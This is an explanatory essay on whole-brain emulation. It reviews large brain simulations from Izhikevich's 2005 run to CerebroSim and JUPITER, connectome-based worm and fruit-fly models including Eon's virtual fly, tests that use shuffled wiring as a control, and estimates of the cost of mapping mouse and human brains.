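Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain it represents. A model of the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, could therefore omit any 8.6 billion of them and still qualify, however crudely it represented the rest.

Their standard for a "minimal brain emulation" is much more demanding. The table sets it beside the level just below it on their scale.

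| Property | One level below | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Complex statistical rules, sometimes with partial wiring data | Complete, accurate connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | Some diversity among neurons | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | Extensive, such as rules based on spike timing | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
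| Neuron model | Point neurons | Neurons with compartments |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |

A model that included every neuron in a brain and their measured wiring would be "whole brain", but it would not be a minimal emulation if it used leaky integrate-and-fire cells and fixed synapses. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a shorter list of requirements: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all four.

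These standards involve judgement. In his guide, Schons, who led the 2025 report, accepts millisecond resolution, adds a virtual body to the requirements, and notes that no official definition exists. Nobody has shown that intelligence needs every item on either list. Zanichelli and colleagues say experiments should determine which details matter. They recommend collecting as much detail as possible in worms, fish larvae and flies, then finding out which parts a model needs to match the animal.

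In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) removed neurons from simulations of the fly's nervous system. For two tasks, with everything else unchanged, the smallest adequate circuits they found had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the inputs and outputs that the search had to keep, the two circuits shared 3 of 11 neurons. They also discuss an earlier, reduced walking circuit that reportedly kept its rhythm but no longer adjusted its frequency to the stimulus. Whether a part can be removed therefore depends on what the model has to do and how much error the modeller will accept.

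Mahdavi and colleagues stress that their results describe simulators, not animals. Removing neurons from a simulator cannot show the importance of anything the simulator left out, such as glia. A generally intelligent model would also have to keep learning for months or years, so a detail that does not affect a few seconds of walking could still be essential.

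## What have simulations as large as a brain done?

Nobody has a complete wiring map of any mammal's brain, so anyone who simulates one at full size has to invent most of the connections, usually by generating them from statistics. Several teams have used this method to simulate as many neurons as the human brain has, the earliest in 2005.

### One second in fifty days

Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist in San Diego, finished his simulation on 27 October 2005. In a statement reproduced in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, he reported that the model had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square and parts of the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. The simulated neurons fired in patterns like those recorded from mammals. The model also produced alpha and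 gamma rhythms, regular waves that electrodes detect in living brains, and clusters of its neurons switched between active and quiet states.

Computing one second of this activity took 27 processors 50 days, so the model ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain. At that speed, a ten-minute conversation would last more than 80 years. According to the web page *large brain simulations*, the human-sized version kept the anatomy of a smaller model but had no plasticity. This meant it could not learn, though one second would have been too short to learn much anyway. The rhythms are some evidence that its circuits fired like a mammal's, but the run could not have revealed intelligence.

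### IBM's cat

Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), the IBM team that included Modha, simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. They based the connections on measurements of the cortex and thalamus. The network filled all 144 terabytes of the machine's main memory. Their earlier rat-sized model, with 55 million neurons, took nine seconds to simulate one second of activity when neurons fired once a second on average, and proportionally longer at higher firing rates.

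Scientific American later ran an item headlined *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain, and All of the Cat Brain* (2011). IBM's model matched the size of a cat's cortex, but it did not reproduce cat behavior such as stalking, climbing or finding the way home.

Markram complained publicly that the neurons and synapses in IBM's simulator were too simple. His description was accurate, since the simulator used point neurons. He also implied that more biological detail would bring a model closer to a real brain, and he was already running a project on that principle.

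### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with the rat brain. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team based the model neurons, which had branches and several kinds of ion channel, on measurements of a sample of real cells. They had no map of the tissue's actual synapses, so their software packed the model cells together, found where branches nearly touched, and kept a share of those contacts as synapses according to rules based on biological data. The simulated tissue reproduced a number of laboratory results, and it switched between synchronised and unsynchronised firing when the team changed the calcium level. It had no body and no task to perform. The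 project later published a model with 4.2 million neurons, which, according to Schons, is less than 10 percent of a rat's brain.

Markram had wanted to simulate a human brain from the start. In 2006 he said in Boston University's *Mind over matter* that the work would probably "outlive all of us", but three years later he gave his ten-year forecast. Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* describes his next venture, the Human Brain Project, as a plan for a single computer model covering everything from ion channels to conscious decision-making.

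He knew that much of the data he needed did not exist, and he expected to predict it. According to National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain*, his team put the most effort into listing which genes are active in which neurons. From that list he hoped to deduce the mix of cell types in each region and the electrical behaviour of each type, and perhaps even to grow the neurons' branches in simulation.

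In 2013 the European Commission awarded the project a grant of 1 billion euros, but it did not produce a simulated human brain. A retrospective in the magazine Orbiter, ten years after Markram's forecast, described an intense backlash from neuroscientists, who disagreed even about how to study the brain. Schons credits the work with useful tools and data, and modellers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany say the software and digital workflows of EBRAINS, the research platform that grew out of the project, are crucial to their work. The outcome counts heavily against Markram's hope of filling the gaps quickly by prediction, but it doesn't show how a finished model would behave, because nobody finished one.

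### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

Late in 2025 an American and Japanese team modelled a much larger piece of brain in high detail. Their model, announced by the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, covered a mouse's whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It ran on more than 145,000 nodes of Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Each neuron had branches along which signals travelled, as in Markram's model. The biological data came from the Allen Institute in Seattle, which keeps databases of cell types and of the connections between regions. Those databases do not list every synapse in a mouse. According to Schons, the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone had imaged in enough detail for a wiring map measured about one cubic millimetre, so modellers still had to make assumptions about the rest.

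The team wants to use the model to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages a network. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told SciTechDaily that the run was a technical milestone on the way to whole-brain models, "eventually even human models". Tadashi Yamazaki, who worked on it in Tokyo, called it only the first step. The Fugaku model simulates the cortex, but most of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons lie outside it. The model also has no body to sense or move with, and in October 2025 Schons knew of no rodent brain model that controlled a simulated one.

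### Human size again, on faster machines

In 2013, Markus Diesmann, a physicist at Jülich, and his team used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate a network of 1.73 billion simpler neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate, 2,400 times slower than real time. According to RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute that announced the run, the team connected the neurons at random and ran the simulation to test the software, not to gain new insight.

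Later teams simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model, the Digital Brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). According to Schons, a basic human-scale model on about that many GPUs ran 120 times slower than real time because the connections between the GPUs were too slow. At that pace, a ten-minute conversation would take 20 hours, and an eighteen-year upbringing would take more than two thousand years.

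CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues presented in September 2026, is larger still, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses simulated on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The team derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, including a type of scan that traces bundles of nerve fibres by how water moves along them. Such scans can guide how strongly one region connects to another, but they cannot show which cell connects to which, so the software has to generate the individual synapses.

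It also saves memory by regenerating synapses whenever it needs them instead of storing them all. This works because the same random-number procedure always returns the same connections. Learning would make this harder, because a synapse changed by experience would no longer match the one the procedure produces, and the computer would have to store the difference.

Most of the ingenuity in these simulations goes into delivering spikes. In CerebroSim the average message between processes is 357 bytes, while the machine's links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going the same way. Because a spike takes time to travel from one neuron to the next, they can also have the computer send it while other calculations continue. They report that the program kept 91 percent of its efficiency as they enlarged the model and the machine together,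 and they argue that this makes studies of brain disorders practical. This is a strong engineering result, but it measures the computer's performance and doesn't depend on whether the simulated brain does anything useful.

### The JUPITER announcement

In late 2025, reports described a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that Diesmann's team had shown that a network could have as many neurons (20 billion) and connections (100 trillion) as the cortex.

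The largest simulation in the underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), was smaller than that. It had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of a different machine, Leonardo in Italy. The computing centre's rules limited larger runs. To study larger networks, the researchers had four processors each build the share of a huge network that it would hold if thousands of others were present, and measured the memory and time this took. No spikes passed through these partial networks. The figures for JUPITER are extrapolated from such tests.

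Even the projected network would resemble a cortex only in size. The test model has two populations of neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory, and any neuron can in principle connect to any other. Golosio and colleagues also estimate that 35 trillion connections is about a tenth of the number in the human cortex, so 100 trillion would be a little under a third.

NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, a June 2026 review of the supercomputer's work, includes one brain project, CytoNet. CytoNet is an AI model rather than a simulation of spiking neurons, and researchers trained it on images of 21 post-mortem brains to recognise how cells are arranged.

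The Jülich group has also worked with a smaller but much more realistic network. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and represents each of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex by a patch of one square millimetre. On 32 GPUs it ran about 15 times slower than real time. It reproduces the cortical activity of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest.

### Do large networks do different things?

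Tangermann quotes Diesmann as saying of the JUPITER plans that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". Diesmann's published work supports a narrower claim than the prediction that intelligence appears at a critical size, which a quick reading of the quote might suggest.

van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2014), in *Scalability of asynchronous networks*, studied what goes wrong when modellers use a small network to stand in for a large one. Suppose each neuron receives $K$ synapses of strength $J$ from the network. The network's influence on itself is roughly proportional to $JK$, and the random fluctuations it feeds to each neuron are proportional to $J^2K$. A modeller who changes $K$ has to change $J$ as well, and no choice of $J$ keeps both quantities fixed.

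They enlarged a network of 10,000 inhibitory neurons to 50,000, which multiplied $K$ by five. Scaling $J$ as $1/\sqrt{K}$ kept the fluctuations the same but raised the feedback by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2, which caused large oscillations in the network. Scaling $J$ as $1/K$ preserved both the feedback and the timing pattern of the correlations between neurons. They then adjusted the external noise to keep the total noise constant.

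The second method has a limit in the other direction. Shrinking a network this way makes its internal fluctuations grow as $1/K$, and the modeller has to reduce the outside noise to compensate. Once the outside noise reaches zero, the modeller cannot compensate any further, so some networks cannot be made much smaller without changing how they fire.

Steady firing and oscillation are different kinds of activity, so "qualitatively different" is a fair description. But the oscillation in this example came from one way of adjusting the synapses, and the network of the same size without that adjustment kept firing steadily. The study measured firing rates and correlations, and didn't test any abilities. Correlated firing could still affect abilities indirectly, because it drives plasticity in many models, so a network of the wrong size might learn the wrong things. That is a good reason to build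 full-sized models, but not to expect a random network to reason or use language once it is large enough.

Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex answered in the same article that even if researchers can match a brain's size, "we can't make simulations of the brain". The two men's statements are compatible, because researchers could use a full-sized network to settle questions about oscillations even if it lacked every connection that a particular brain uses to recognise a face. Both men co-wrote *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a network model with a realistic density of connections.

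### A smaller model that performs tasks

The blogger who reproduced Izhikevich's statement was more interested in the smallest and simplest brain that would show intelligence. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Chris Eliasmith and colleagues, 2012) describes Spaun, a model closer to that idea. Spaun has about 2.5 million point neurons, 1/40,000 as many as Izhikevich's model, and originally needed hours of computing for each simulated second.

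Spaun receives images of digits and symbols and draws its answers with a simulated arm. It can perform eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list, counting, answering questions about a list and completing a pattern of numbers. In one task it learns which of several options brings the most reward. Its builders did not alter the model between tasks.

Eliasmith's team, however, designed Spaun's abilities, such as counting, rather than letting them emerge from a brain-like network. They decided what each part of the model should compute, then calculated connection strengths that would make the neurons compute it. Spaun could not learn an unrelated ninth task by practice, as a person could, so it falls far short of general intelligence.

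Spaun weakens Markram's objection as an explanation of what IBM's simulation was missing. Spaun's neurons are about as simple as IBM's, yet it performs tasks, while Markram's far more detailed simulation of rat tissue performed none. For Spaun's eight tasks, how the neurons were connected mattered more than how many there were or how detailed each one was.

The large runs are good evidence that matching a brain's number of neurons and synapses is not enough to produce intelligent behaviour. They are weak evidence about whether a faithful copy would behave intelligently, because none had the measured wiring of an actual brain and most had no senses, muscles or learning. IBM's simulator did allow synapses to change with the timing of spikes. A living human brain would not show much intelligence either if an experimenter shuffled its connections, fixed their strengths, cut it off from its body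 and watched it for one second.

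## What have models built from real wiring diagrams done?

Spaun performed its tasks because its designers worked out which connections it needed. When a modeller starts from an animal's measured wiring, most of the design comes from evolution, and the modeller can test how much behaviour the wiring produces. Most of this work has been on a worm and a fruit fly.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. By 1986 researchers had mapped the connections between them from electron microscope images, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent mapping of zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron. Forty years after the worm's map appeared, no model reproduces everything the animal does.

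A laptop can simulate 302 simple neurons, so computing power is not the obstacle to simulating the worm. The worm's wiring map, like any other, lacks the strengths of the connections, and it misses chemical signals that pass between cells without a synapse. When researchers used calcium imaging to follow activity through living worms, the wiring alone was a poor predictor of how that activity spread.

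Researchers have had more success modelling one behaviour at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models with measured wiring and a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. These models can run in a closed loop, where each movement changes what the worm senses next. But a model fitted to crawling may be quite inaccurate for feeding or egg-laying. Some researchers propose activating the worm's neurons systematically with light and recording how the others respond, which would supply many of the missing numbers.

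### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an early release of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a computer simulation, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

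They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave every cell the same properties: a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Each neuron $i$ also has an input variable $g_i$, which jumps when a spike arrives and fades over about 5 milliseconds:

$$20\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad 5\,\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

with time in milliseconds. A spike from neuron $j$ raises or lowers $g_i$ by

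$$w_{ji} = s_j\, n_{ji}\, W$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ on the map, $s_j$ is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, and $W$ is 0.275 millivolts.

Shiu and colleagues set the signs using a machine-learning program that had predicted, from the microscope images, which transmitter each synapse releases. They treated a whole neuron as inhibitory if most of its synapses appeared to use GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

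Solving the equations shows that when two neurons share ten excitatory synapses, one spike raises the receiving cell's voltage by at most 0.43 millivolts, and the voltage peaks about nine milliseconds after the spike arrives. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting cell needs spikes at about 162 excitatory synapses at once to fire. Activity therefore spreads only where many connections converge or where cells fire in quick succession.

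$W$ was the only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that sugar-sensing cells firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. They took the other physical values from earlier measurements and models, and did not train the network.

### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed tube through which it feeds. Taste cells at the tip send spikes into the brain, a few layers of intermediate neurons pass the signal on, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, 45 neurons responded when the sugar-sensing cells fired 10 times a second, and 455 responded when they fired 200 times a second. The MN9 opposite the stimulated cells fired more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way a real fly bends its proboscis towards food.

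The team had chosen $W$ to make sugar drive MN9, so the firing of MN9 was weak evidence for the model. Its predictions about the intermediate neurons were a better test. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of these neurons that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. The model predicted that all ten would respond, and that eight of them could activate MN9.

Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to lift. The model had predicted that activating 11 of the types would lift it, and 10 of those did. Four of the 95 types that the model had predicted would have no such effect also lifted the proboscis.

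Eon Systems, a company that Shiu later joined, announced that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Human Progress reprinted the sentence, and Futurism presented the figure as a finding of the original research. The paper gives 91 percent for the 164 predictions that the team could check, and 84 percent when the results of the light-activation screen are excluded. The 95 percent figure may come from that screen, where the model was right about 101 of 106 neuron types. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting no effect every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. None of these percentages measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

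Some of the individual predictions are more impressive than the averages. Researchers had thought that taste cells called Ir94e neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these cells suppressed MN9, but too weakly to overcome a strong sugar signal. Likewise, activating the cells in live flies reduced their response to weak sugar water but did not stop them responding to strong sugar water. The prediction depended on more than the wiring, though, because the suppression disappeared when the team made glutamate excitatory in the model.

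The model also correctly predicted activity in a separate circuit, the one that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells connect directly to a grooming neuron, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would robustly activate the neuron, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excites three inhibitory cells that cancel its direct effect, which counting only the direct synapses would not reveal.

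Some of the model's errors may come from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, so switching on an inhibitory cell can't release another cell from inhibition. This may be why the model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not lift the proboscis. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. Usnea cells seem to signal with neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

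### Wiring plus a task

Shiu and colleagues could give all neurons the same properties because they asked mostly yes-or-no questions. Lappalainen and colleagues wanted to predict how cells in the fly's visual system respond to moving images, where timing matters. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types and took the connections from measured wiring. They assumed that cells of one type share properties, which left 734 unknown parameters.

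They found these numbers by training the model to detect motion in video clips. A second, smaller network used the simulated fly neurons' activity to estimate which way each part of the image was moving. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly neurons had to compare earlier and later images. The team used no recordings of neural activity in training.

The researchers trained 50 models from different starting values and compared the ten best with 26 published studies. The models' typical prediction of whether a cell responds more to brightening or to dimming was right for all 32 cell types where biologists already knew the answer. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones.

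When the team kept the wiring but chose the unknown numbers at random, the models still predicted responses to brightening and dimming but did poorly on the direction of motion. Models trained on the same task with only a rough map of which cell types connect to which also predicted neural activity poorly. Good predictions required both the detailed wiring and the training.

Even together, these did not always determine how a cell type behaved. In some of the 50 models, the cells known as T4c preferred upward motion, as real T4c cells do. In others they preferred downward motion, and in the rest they had no preference. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group had the lowest error by a very small margin. One recording from a real T4c cell would identify the correct group, and would also determine the behaviour of two cell types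 that feed into it.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious and describes the work as an integration of existing models.

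The brain was Shiu's model, and the body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turned what the body touched or tasted into activity in sensory neurons, ran the brain model, read a few output neurons and moved the body accordingly. The table shows which parts of this loop were measured and which came from engineers or other models.

| Part of the loop | Where it came from |
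|---|---|
| Which brain neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured in a real fly |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Predicted from microscope images |
| Voltage, threshold and timing of each neuron | One set of values for all neurons |
| How strongly taste or virtual dust stimulates the sensory cells | Chosen by engineers |
| Which output neurons steer, start walking, groom or feed | A small set, chosen from earlier experiments |
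| How far a given firing rate turns or speeds up the body | Set by hand |
| The movements of the legs | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 steer the simulated fly, and oDN1 sets its forward speed. These are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. A real fly has more than a thousand of them, and they work in groups. The video also shows activity in the visual system, which Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

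Eon compares its method with predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable if the aim is to study when a fly turns or stops, but it means the wiring did not produce the walking. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the simulation leaves out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons convert commands to turn or stop into coordinated steps in a real fly. According to the essay, a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video.

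Other virtual flies support this criticism. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. According to *Муха на экране* ("A fly on the screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, a group led by Bingni Brunton at the University of Washington turned the worm's connectome into a network, fed it sensory signals from a virtual fly's body, and trained a small network to translate its output into leg movements. This "digital sphinx" walked convincingly on six legs, although a worm has no legs and its whole nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly uses to drive its leg muscles. Lifelike walking is therefore very weak evidence that the simulated brain controlling it is accurate.

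Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. According to the essay, Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Neither version meets the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal emulation. Eon warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. The useful contribution is the closed loop, in which researchers can now replace the supplied parts one by one. However, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, as of March Eon had released code for the brain model but not for its link to the body.

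### Maps with a nerve cord, and flies that play games

Eon's fly lacked a nerve cord. On 8 June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord together. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reports that, according to the team's analysis, local circuits near the relevant body parts, rather than a central hub in the brain, control many behaviours. If so, a model without the nerve cord lacks many of the circuits that produce movement.

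A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons, followed in the journal *Cell* on 3 September. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) had released it the previous October as a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Biologists can now compare the sexes neuron by neuron, and modellers can trace a path from a sense organ through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles.

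Within days, people were posting videos of the connectome playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind them. Most of the demonstrations whose code he found did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own connections until the system played. Mineault considers the wiring irrelevant in these cases because the skill comes from the training.

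He considered a working loop through an intact connectome still a research problem. Researchers have started working on it. *The cyborg fly*, a preprint from November 2026 that draws on both new maps, has the subtitle "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins". That result would fit the other evidence, in which measured wiring works best for short paths from a sense to a muscle.

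Mineault also suggests that flies may be an unusually favourable case because their brains are wired in much the same way from one fly to the next, and the wiring largely determines what a circuit does. In the mammalian cortex, what a circuit does depends much more on learning. Shiu's model could predict feeding without any training partly because feeding is innate. Flies can also learn, but Shiu's model cannot because its synapses are fixed. Lappalainen and colleagues used training to find unknown numbers in their model, and this training does not represent anything a fly learns during its life. These models therefore provide no direct evidence about general intelligence.

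### What happens when the wires are shuffled?

If a model with a fly's wiring holds a steady course, the wiring may be responsible, or any network with as many neurons and connections might do just as well. A modeller can check by rewiring the network at random and repeating the test. If the shuffled networks succeed equally often, the test shows no benefit from the real arrangement.

Shiu and colleagues ran a check of this kind. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 after they shuffled the strengths across the network. This is good evidence that the signal follows a specific path instead of spreading throughout the brain. However, the test is fairly easy to pass. Even strong sugar stimulation activates fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's neurons, so a shuffled network with equally sparse activity would rarely activate one particular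 cell by chance. The team had also tuned $W$ on the real wiring, and a stricter comparison would retune it for each shuffled network.

A stricter control preserves more of the original network. The modeller picks two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their ends, so that A connects to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs but has different partners. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) applies this method to the brain of a fly larva, with a target of ten swaps for every connection. The shuffled networks reproduced the overall size and shape of the brain's response, but the routes that particular inputs took depended on the exact wiring, as did some patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells.

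The fly's compass is a less clear case. A ring of neurons tracks which way the fly is facing, and activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that a researcher named Yad trained a 434-neuron model with the male fly's compass wiring to remember a heading. Its typical error was 1.7 degrees. The model beat 29 of 30 fully random networks, but only 24 of 30 randomized networks in which each neuron kept its number of connections.

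Ranking the real network among the 31 helps show whether the second result could be luck. Six shuffled networks did at least as well, so if the real wiring were nothing special, it would have a $(6+1)/31$ chance, or about 0.23, of ranking this high. For the fully random networks, the chance is $2/31$, or about 0.065. Neither meets the usual standard of 0.05. When the model had to update its heading during turns, with the turning signal sent equally to all cells of one type, all 30 networks that kept their numbers of connections did better than the real wiring.

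Shuffled networks can also succeed by a different method. Lightly or moderately shuffled compasses, with 25 to 60 percent of the swaps used in a complete shuffle, remembered headings worse than completely shuffled ones. The proposed explanation is that a moderate shuffle breaks the ring without replacing it, while training can turn a thoroughly shuffled network into a distorted loop that works over short periods. Testing behaviour alone would not reveal this difference in mechanism.

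Shuffling a connectome may give the resulting network an unfair advantage. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) found no difference between a connectome and two kinds of shuffled network on the main measure of success, and by the last test the connectome had fallen behind. In the real wiring, only 0.012 percent of the smell system's output goes directly to the neurons that command movement. In the shuffled networks, more than 10 percent did, which gave them a shortcut from smell to action. When Park added the shortcut to the real connectome, its score rose in all ten runs. Rewiring the same region without creating shortcuts made almost no difference.

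Shuffled networks can measure the wiring's contribution only if they match the real network in everything except the feature being tested. Even the swapping method ignores the positions of the neurons, so it allows connections too long to occur in a brain. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) therefore argues that beating rewired networks is not enough, and that the model should also perform the task with its other settings taken from independent measurements. A fair version of the test for Eon's fly would replace the brain with a suitably matched shuffle, adjust the hand-set links to the body with equal care, and see whether the fly still reached the banana.

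## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

The fly models are built from a map of a brain of about 0.04 cubic millimetres. A human brain is roughly 30 million times larger. To emulate one, researchers would need its wiring diagram, enough recordings to work out how its neurons behave, and a computer that can run the emulation. They are closest to having the computer, provided that fairly simple model neurons are good enough.

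### How much of a mammal's brain has anyone mapped?

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected the axons of only about 1,700 of the neurons. The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about one cubic millimetre. Researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully checked and corrected 104 neurons.

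Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for how much of a human brain this sample represents: 0.00007 percent in their text and 0.000001 percent in a table. They put the volume of a human brain at 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. Taking 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the share is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}200{,}000} \approx 0.00008\text{ percent}.$$

So the figure in the text is about right, and the one in the table is about 80 times too small, perhaps because someone added a percent sign to the fraction, roughly 0.000001, without converting it.

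The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae, which is encouraging, but mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. In the mouse sample, a person needs about 40 hours to correct the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal cell, among the hardest types to trace, which would cost $400 at $10 an hour. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To do it for $10 billion, researchers would have to map each neuron for about 12 cents.

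The images would also take up a great deal of storage. At two bytes for each 10-nanometre cube of tissue, images of a whole mouse brain would take about one exabyte ($10^{18}$ bytes), and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes ($10^{21}$ bytes). One estimate for 2025 put the world's total digital storage at about 16 zettabytes. But compression software has shrunk electron microscope images by a factor of 128 without making the neurons harder to reconstruct, which would reduce the human brain images to about 20 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues think a well-funded project could handle this much data.

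### Why one estimate for a mouse is $7 billion and another $100 million

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost and time needed to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's essay in Asimov Press, the charity expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The whole project could take 17 years. Schons thinks there is now a path to doing it in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron.

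Most of the difference comes from proofreading, and Schons's figure depends on three recent advances. Expansion microscopy can enlarge tissue about twentyfold. The research organisation E11 Bio has developed protein barcodes that give neurons distinct colours. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, assembles traced fragments into neurons and checks whether their shapes are plausible. Schons says it can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

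At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres would take about 6.5 million hours. If these are hours of human work paid at $10 each, proofreading would cost $65 million, leaving only $35 million of Schons's budget to prepare and image the whole brain.

The plan also assumes that the three methods will work together on a much larger scale. The reported gains from PATHFINDER came from high-quality electron microscope images, not from expanded tissue under a light microscope. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes in about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. To produce them, neurons need new genes, which researchers deliver with viruses. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. Schons's price is a reasonable target for a development programme, but no one has shown that a complete mouse brain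 can be mapped for close to that amount. The larger current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of a mouse brain.

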